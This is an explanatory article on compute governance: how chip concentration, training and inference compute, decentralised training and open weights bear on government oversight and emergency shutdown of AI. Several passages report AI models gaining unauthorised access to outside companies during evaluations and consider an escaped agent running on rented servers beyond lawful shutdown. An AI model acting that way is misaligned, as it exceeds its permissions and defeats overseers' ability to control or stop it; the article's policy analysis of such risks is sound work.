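# Concentrated AI compute as a basis for government oversight and emergency shutdown

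## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute governance means monitoring, steering or restricting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it depends on. "Compute" here means the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Companies train the most capable models, and mostly run them, on specialised chips in large data centres. Few companies own such data centres, and they depend on a handful of chip suppliers. Many researchers and some legislators infer from this that a government could monitor or stop large-scale AI work by controlling the hardware.

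In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in detail that certain facts about hardware make compute easier to govern than the data and algorithms that also go into an AI model. They credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to notice, in 2018, how much compute matters for governance. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

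### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI models. Most of those calculations can run in parallel because few depend on another's result. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the coming years of AI, gives this as the reason AI chips far outperform the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The usual reference chip is the H100 from the American company Nvidia. It is rated at about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, called the TPU and the Trainium respectively.

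Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers have used this total to set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) cite thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order of October 2023 and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. The US order required developers to report runs above its threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At its rated speed, the machine with 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023 would take 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Each chip is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ in five million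 seconds. A real run would take longer, because chips do not sustain their rated speed for weeks.

Owners hold chips of different makes and ages, so counting them requires a common unit. The research institute Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the figure for an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the global stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026.

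A cluster is a set of AI chips linked so closely that they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues calculate that Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the computers and their power supply, cooling and network links. One of the largest is Colossus, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its Grok models. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a hall bigger than a dozen football fields that, running at full power for a year, would use as much electricity as 200,000 American homes. A single training job can take up an entire campus. The chips compute and exchange results in step, so the site's power demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, according to Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) in *From Barrier to Bridge*.

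The company that owns a chip is often not the company that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

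### Training, weights and inference

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A program passes enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. This takes a large number of chips for weeks or months, though the number considered large keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with the equivalent of one million H100 chips could now simultaneously train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

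The finished weights are only a file. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Running a trained model to get output from it is called inference. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips for inference than its developer needed for training, "perhaps only a few dozen" in the estimate of Sastry and colleagues. Serving the public takes many more, because a company with a billion users runs a great many copies. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that, because a single copy needs so few chips, a dangerous system could run at many more places than could have trained it, and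 that those places are smaller and harder for governments to spot.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons for governing AI through compute. The first is that compute is important to AI development. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships by which a model's performance on its training task improves as its developer uses more compute. Developers have acted on these findings, and the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The second reason is that four properties of compute make it easier for governments to control than anything else that goes into a model.

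The machines used to train frontier models are detectable because they are so large. Each contains tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts, costs up to several billion dollars to build and needs permits and a grid connection. It is hard to build one unnoticed, though Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial plant. They also concede that a building's location shows little about its use, since most large data centres also do ordinary computing.

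Sastry and colleagues call chips excludable because the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone who needs compute must have chips or rent them, and whoever has them can refuse access or, as a last resort, unplug them. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that while one person uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Data and algorithms are different because once somebody has published a dataset or paper, others can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

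Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a regulator can set a numerical limit and work out whether a given cluster could exceed it. Sastry and colleagues treat talent as a further input alongside data and algorithms, but there is no comparable measure of a research team's skill, and citation counts are a poor substitute.

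The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that TSMC depended on. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. Newcomers cannot enter such markets quickly. ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

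Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

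The ratings are Sastry and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. Compute is the only column rated "high" throughout, while the trained model, which might do the harm, is hard to detect and quantify. They therefore want regulators to start with compute. In their view, rules on the use of finished models would also be necessary but would not protect against the gravest risks, because individual copies run on few chips and thieves can steal weights. In *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge press release on the paper, co-author Haydn Belfield likens trying to govern models as people deploy them to "chasing shadows". He prefers the example of nuclear regulation, which focuses on uranium, a vital input that has to go through a long, difficult and expensive process.

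According to the paper, a government could use control of compute to see who is developing what, shift computing capacity towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. The examples range from a registry of AI chips to a "start switch" for risky training runs that several parties would have to activate together. The paper's nineteen authors did not agree on which of these measures would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write in a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that it is healthy for readers to suspect a bias towards AI developers for that reason.

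### The argument in eight premises

Compute is easier to govern than data, but that alone does not show that a government could use it to oversee or stop advanced AI. This stronger conclusion requires all of the following.

1. Dangerous AI needs much compute. Nobody can train a model capable of catastrophic harm, or run it on a harmful scale, with a small number of chips.
2. That compute has few owners and sits at few sites.
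3. Authorities can find the sites, including any that an owner would rather hide.
4. Outsiders can check how the owners and their customers use the machines, for instance whether a cluster is training a new model or serving an old one.
5. Authorities can deny new chips to those who break the rules.
6. Somebody can stop the machines in time, before the harm is done or the model has moved elsewhere.
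7. Somebody has the authority to stop them, under a law that a company or a court will recognise at the moment of need.
8. Governments can hold rival states to the same rule.

The four properties support some of these premises and have little bearing on others. Detectability supports premise 3. Quantifiability partly supports premise 4, because a count of chips shows how much work they could do but not what kind. Excludability and the concentrated supply chain support premise 5, and excludability also supports premise 6. Premises 7 and 8 concern law and diplomacy, so the properties of chips cannot settle them.

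An argument that depends on eight premises can be weak even if each premise is likely to be true. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were all independent, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43 per cent (0.9⁸). These premises are not independent, because a small number of sites is easier to find and inspect than a large one. More importantly, some of the things a government might want to do do not require all eight.

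### Oversight, halt and emergency shutdown

People who call for control over AI compute may want audits of developers, a permanent ban on "superintelligence" or a "kill switch". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that American legislators have pursued all three, with one bill for audits, another that would require a kill switch and a planned bill for the ban.

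Oversight means knowing what developers train and run, and does not require the power to stop any of it. Oversight depends on premises 1 to 4, and on premise 7 only in that someone must have the right to demand reports and send inspectors.

A halt is a planned and lasting stop to a class of AI work, such as all training above a compute threshold. Speed hardly matters, since developers could have weeks of notice, so the argument no longer depends on the demanding form of premise 6. Premises 5 and 8 become essential, because a halt that lasts for years gives evaders time to build new clusters and a rival state that has not joined time to move ahead.

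An emergency shutdown stops, within minutes to days, a model, cluster or facility that is causing or threatening harm. It depends almost entirely on premises 6 and 7 and on knowing which machines are running the model. The supply of new chips doesn't matter over a few days, and other states matter only if copies run on their territory. Premise 1 takes on a different meaning here, because a copy that needs fewer chips can restart in more places.

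A government can have oversight of AI compute without being able to shut it down in an emergency. Colgan and colleagues consider an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control and runs on rented machines at a known data centre. They find that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough to stop it. This would be true even if officials had complete knowledge of the site.

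*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that Anthropic discovered three incidents since April 2026 in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies during security evaluations. Anthropic found them when it reviewed its evaluations after a similar case at OpenAI. It could presumably have stopped its own models on any day in those months, but an emergency shutdown is only useful if the people who control it know they have a reason to use it.

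Stopping AI systems quickly can also leave the wider course of AI development unchanged. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by cutting off every user worldwide, according to DevX's *AI Safety Shouldn’t Mean Hitting the Kill Switch*, an opinion piece critical of the order. Such an order takes deployed models out of service but does not prevent anyone from training new ones. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* also points out that stopping one company generally does not stop the others.

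A successful halt to training would not guarantee an emergency shutdown either. If the major powers agreed to end all training above 10²⁶ FLOP and everybody complied for two years, the models that already exist would still be in use. Thieves could copy the weights of one of them and run it on a few dozen chips in an office building without breaking the training limit, and the inspectors who watch the large clusters would have no reason to look there.

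## How much compute it takes to train and to run an advanced model

Premise 1, that dangerous AI needs much compute, is much safer for training a model than for running one.

### The chips a training run needs

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating for one chip. Chips reach only a fraction of that speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips.

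The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so xAI would have needed about 145,000 H100s to train Grok 4 in that time.

Epoch AI also estimated the chip time directly, from what xAI had disclosed about an earlier model, at 246 million H100-hours, or 102,500 chips running for 100 days. The two figures agree only if the chips achieved about 56 per cent of 10¹⁵, which would be a very good rate. xAI's public statements are vague and Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty, so the number of chips is best read as somewhere above a hundred thousand. On the same assumptions, the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 130 megawatts over the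 100 days.

There seems to be no public compute estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose developers don't release their weights or training details. Even the figures for older closed models are often educated guesses. Epoch AI inferred its figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, and labels it "low-precision". It also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 725,000 H100s for 100 days. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000.

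A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Grok 4's run would need about 54,000 H100s if spread over nine months, and about 40,000 over a full year. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are a mistake, since a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. A developer who wants to avoid a regulator's notice might accept that disadvantage, but a longer run can reduce the number of chips only a few times over, not a thousandfold.

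The formula also leaves out some of the compute a developer uses. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article, says that "training compute" usually means the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a large, general dataset. This excludes test runs and later fine-tuning, though the EU's AI Act counts more of this work. At all three companies for which Epoch AI could make the comparison, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for less than half of spending on research compute. Anyone training a frontier model therefore needs at least twice the compute that the formula gives, unless they already know how to train one and need only the final run.

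### The chips a finished model needs

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token: two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Running the finished model takes only the first two. INTELLECT-1, a small model from the start-up Prime Intellect, has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 10²² operations (FLOP). A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as three billion such answers.

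Running one copy of a model therefore takes very little arithmetic compared with training it, but it requires enough memory to hold the weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them are just enough to hold such a model. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each leave some room for the text the model is working on.

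The world has about 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of AI compute. A cluster of 145,000 could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days, so the world's supply is enough for roughly a hundred such clusters. A group of 16 is enough to run a copy of a leading open model, so the same supply could run more than 900,000 copies. This comparison is rough because H100e measures speed and not memory, but a more precise one would not close a gap this large.

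This is why stopping training is much easier than stopping use. A training run needs a very large cluster for months, and if the authorities interrupt it halfway, the developer has only an unfinished model. A finished model can run on any of several hundred thousand groups of chips, and if somebody stops it on one, its user can load the file on another. Barnett concludes that a government that wants to restrain dangerous AI should prevent its training, because containing it afterwards would mean watching every cluster that could run it.

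Serving many people still takes large clusters. If a hundred million people each asked INTELLECT-1 for ten answers a day, answering them would use more compute within three days than training the model did. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that running a widely used system eventually takes several orders of magnitude more compute than training it. Newcomers also have little spare capacity to rent. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply (*AI scaling*). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) does not count releasing a model's weights as spreading its capabilities on a large scale, because running the model at scale still requires specialised chips, which are mostly in central clusters and cost more than most users can afford.

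Whether a dangerous use needs a large cluster depends on the harm. Someone who wants expert advice on making a pathogen needs to run only one copy of the model for a few weeks. Someone who wants to defraud millions of people, or to set thousands of AI agents to work on designing a better AI, needs many sets of chips, though fewer than one per agent, because each set can handle many conversations at once. Premise 1 is plausible for harms that require activity on a large scale, but it fails for harms that require only competence once an uncontrolled copy of the model exists.

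### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett collects estimates of how quickly the requirement falls, which range from 3x to 60x a year. After two years at 3x, a capability that took 145,000 chips would take about 16,000 (145,000 ÷ 9), which is still a large and expensive cluster. After two years at 60x, it would take about 40 (145,000 ÷ 3,600), or five servers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, about 2.5x a year, the capability would take about 23,000 chips after two years.

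Premise 1 would hold for a long time at the low end of this range, but not for long at the high end. The range is probably wide partly because "the same capability" can mean the same score on an easy test or a hard one. Similarly, Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level chosen.

Legal thresholds become outdated at the same rate. A model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would fall below a limit of 10²⁶ after about 18 months at 3x a year, and after about five months at 60x. The regulator then has to lower the limit and watch smaller clusters. Barnett points out that this cannot go on forever, because if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. The number of chips needed would fall from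 145,000 to one in nearly eleven years at 3x and just under three at 60x, though nobody knows whether either rate would last that long.

The usual reply is that efficiency helps everyone, including those with the most compute. A company with 145,000 chips that finds a method three times as efficient would still use all of them, to train a model that would previously have needed 435,000. On this view, the most advanced models still come from the largest clusters, while smaller clusters gain capabilities that used to be at the frontier.

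Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any useful innovation quickly, wherever it comes from. Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies can learn enough from the leaders to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep working during that time. In practice, followers do not seem to copy the leaders that easily. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily copy what works.

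This is more reassuring if a model's danger depends on how it compares with other models. A model that breaks into computer networks may be dangerous only while it is better than the models defending them, in which case the danger stays with models near the frontier, in large clusters. But a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous even if better models exist, although those models might help develop vaccines or detect the attempt. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues more generally that a responsible developer at the frontier could use its lead to prepare defences before a capability spreads.

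For absolute dangers, then, the need for compute only gives governments a head start. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the level that Grok 4's training compute could produce in 2025, and a hostile group has 1,000 H100s and can train for 100 days. The group would reach that level in four and a half years if training efficiency improved 3x a year, or in about 15 months if it improved 60x a year. A government could do a lot in four and a half years, but many legislatures need more than 15 months to pass a law.

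### Training across several sites

A training run needs a great deal of compute, but perhaps not all in one place. Companies have put it in one place because the chips must communicate often during training. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and then all the groups combine their updates before continuing. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that exchange these updates several times a second. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V3, would take 5,000 years to train this way over typical household connections of 60 megabits a second.

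In 2023 researchers led by Arthur Douillard published a method called DiLoCo that greatly reduces the traffic. All sites start from the same weights, θ. Each site *m* then trains alone for a number of steps and ends with its own version, θₘ. A coordinator averages the differences across the M sites,

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ),

uses the average to update the shared weights, and sends the result back for the next round. If the sites train alone for 500 steps, they need to communicate one five-hundredth as often. The authors found only a small loss of performance at that setting.

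The performance loss grows with the number of sites. Using scaling laws that Zachary Charles and colleagues fitted to DiLoCo in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. To match Grok 4 across eight sites, a developer would need about 217,000 H100s instead of 145,000, or about 27,000 at each site. Each site would draw more than 30 megawatts before cooling, by Sastry and colleagues' figures. Extending the same relationship to 10,000 sites, which Epoch AI itself calls naive, gives a penalty of 6x, so the developer would need 870,000 H100s, about 87 at each site. No single site would attract attention, but the developer would have to obtain more than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute.

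Newer versions of the method address a different problem, hardware failure. In ordinary training every chip waits for the slowest, so one failure can halt the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) splits the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A small program on ordinary processors merges the work of the groups that have sent results, and the others catch up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so there was more than one failure a minute. With eight groups, the chips were doing useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent under a conventional method that also tolerates failures. The resulting models scored about the same on tests of text and images.

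The team only simulated those million chips, and its real experiments used about a thousand. The team reports matching ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. Its largest run by compute, a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, comes to 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/17,000 of Grok 4's run. The method improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew, which is a reason to take it seriously at sizes nobody has reported. It also let the team mix two generations of chips in one run and add spare capacity whenever it became available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports another run, with 12 billion weights, on chips in four regions of the United States that communicated at 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

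How this affects governments depends on who is doing the training. Kryś and colleagues propose calling it "distributed training" when one organisation coordinates a run across distant data centres, and "decentralised training" when many owners contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

Distributed training is already normal at the frontier. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies do this because one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places may be easier to get than ten gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a ten-gigawatt training run could be spread across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Distributed training does little to weaken premise 1, because the run still takes more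 than a hundred thousand chips in very large buildings, and a government can still send an order to a single company.

Decentralised training would be a much more serious problem. Volunteers and small firms would pool their chips over the internet, and a fully decentralised network would keep running whichever member left. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem, though they say no training system was fully decentralised when they wrote. The start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models with about 10 billion weights using chips on different continents. The models scored worse than others of their size, but the companies had mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

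By the end of 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had reached between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI puts at about a thousandth of the frontier. Their compute had been growing about 20x a year, compared with 5x for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the remaining technical problems can be solved, but it does not expect the projects to catch up within the decade because of the supply of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train a leading model of 2023. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has yet found a comparable incentive for strangers to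 lend their AI chips. Prime Intellect used a central cluster to train its larger model, INTELLECT-3.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view of the trend, that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is only distributed computing, so a state would need total control of computing infrastructure to govern it. But Kryś and colleagues observe that the new methods change where the chips can be without reducing how many are needed. A state that controls the supply of chips still has leverage over anyone who needs 200,000 of them.

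That answer is good for today's frontier but weaker for a fixed level of capability, because the effects of better algorithms and distributed training multiply. After two years of progress at 3x, training a model at Grok 4's level would take about 16,000 chips at one site. Spreading the training over eight sites, with the 1.5x penalty, would raise the total to 24,000, or 3,000 per site. A cluster of 3,000 H100s is expensive but no longer unusual. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, and accepts that this would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

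### Longer inference

A developer can also improve a model's results without further training by letting it work longer. "Reasoning" models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Using a million tokens to reach an answer takes at least a thousand times as much compute as using a thousand. A model's capability therefore depends partly on compute that is not included in training thresholds.

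The leading companies have already shifted some of their effort in this direction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, the later model, than for that of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it gained more from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. But the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A regulator who looked only at the size of the final run would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

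Post-training also makes training harder to separate from inference. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the work is running the model, and the machines that do it need not be close together. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 separate machines or clusters, and running the model used four times as much compute as adjusting its weights. Kryś and colleagues mention benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it was made from, though they are unsure whether the decentralised method was the cause.

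Longer inference threatens premise 1 less than it threatens training thresholds, because the additional work also needs chips. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, its users may need the large clusters that regulators would already be watching. A group with 16 chips could in principle do the same work as a company more slowly, but a problem that takes 1,600 chips a day would take 16 chips more than three months. That delay is a real obstacle to an attack that depends on speed, though it may not be one to patient work on a weapon.

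### Open weights and copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. By common estimates, the best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Developers mostly trained these open-weight models in large clusters, so a government that controlled the clusters could have prevented the training. After publication, anyone with two servers can run a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

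The new owners can also modify the model. Fine-tuning and similar enhancements take far less compute than the original training, so Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it into one that is. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. Models modified with less compute would have counted only as derivatives.

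If open-weight models really are only months behind the frontier, a limit on what small clusters can train gives little protection by itself. The public would still get recent frontier capabilities, without waiting for better algorithms or pooled chips. A government would have to stop large developers from training or publishing the dangerous model. At least an identifiable company decides whether to publish, and some companies may stop publishing for commercial reasons. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised projects would matter more in that case, because they could supply the open models that established developers no longer released.

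Weights can spread even if nobody decides to publish them. Sending a terabyte over a 60-megabit household connection would take about a day and a half, whereas training a large model over the same connection would take 5,000 years. Once a copy has left its developer, the authorities may not know that it exists. If a thief has shared it with a small group, the authorities might still stop it from spreading further, but Barnett thinks verifying that they had succeeded would be extremely hard.

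Even an honest developer would have trouble proving that it had deleted a model. Training leaves many copies of the weights, because the developer holds them on many chips at once and saves intermediate versions throughout the run. Inspectors with tamper-proof logs of all these copies could still miss one that somebody had extracted by measuring the physical behaviour of the hardware. The developer is better placed than any outsider to make such a copy. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, and it is worst between rival states, because each could delete a dangerous model in good faith and have no way to convince the other.

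Chips still limit what anyone can do with a copy, and a government may be able to keep a stolen model from running on thousands of machines. To prevent it from running at, all, a government would have to control clusters of a dozen or so chips, and even smaller clusters as models become more efficient to run. Barnett rates the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and wants governments to be ready to restrict training before one exists. He also concedes that nobody can currently tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A government that waits for proof of danger will have to get it from a finished model, which needs only about sixteen chips to run, compared with more than a hundred thousand to train.

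## How concentrated AI compute is

A government that wants to oversee or stop frontier training has to know who holds the chips and where they are. Premise 2 is that few owners hold the compute needed for dangerous AI and that they keep it at few sites. Five American companies hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is good evidence that there are few owners. The evidence that the compute sits at few sites is weaker, except for sites large enough to train a frontier model.

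Almost all the figures come from Epoch AI, which first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, then uses those estimates to work out who owns the chips, who uses them and how many are at each site. An error in the sales estimates would therefore affect the other figures.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Epoch AI's January figure of more than 15 million was an earlier count.) Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if chips go into use one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

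### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. The sixth-largest owner was probably CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, with about 850,000 H100e, or 4 per cent. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent.

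Companies rarely publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners starts with Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For most of 2025, it attributes 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13 per cent to Meta, about 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 per cent to Oracle.

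A share of revenue slightly understates a hyperscaler's share of chips, because large customers pay 5 to 10 per cent less for their servers. If hyperscalers have a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* at 10 per cent, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by a few per cent.

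An earlier edition of these estimates put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds. The most likely explanations are an earlier date and a narrower definition. The share rose from 63 to 71 per cent, so it must have passed two-thirds along the way. Some definitions of "hyperscaler" also exclude Oracle, whose Nvidia chips make up 4 or 5 per cent of the world total on the figures above. Without them, the 71 per cent would fall to about two-thirds.

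The estimate has several gaps. Epoch AI can't attribute about a quarter of Nvidia's compute to specific owners, though many are probably "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Epoch AI also attributes ownership informally. For instance, it counts all of Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre in Memphis, as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. A chip is counted when its maker books the revenue, which may be while the chip is still with the company that assembles the servers.

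Smuggled chips are another gap. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. The top of that range is only 8 per cent of all chips sold, and Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the hyperscalers' share.

These gaps matter to anyone looking for a particular cluster, but they barely weaken the claim that AI compute has few owners. If the five hyperscalers had a fifth less compute than Epoch AI estimates, they would still own 57 per cent of the total.

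### Users

Many of these chips are used by someone other than their owner. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of hyperscalers. xAI has merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and Epoch AI now calls it SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent interval (H100e) |
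|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that were probably running. If the longer installation lag is right, only 12 million were running and the share was 51 per cent. Epoch AI judges that the five probably had less than half.

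The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the first.

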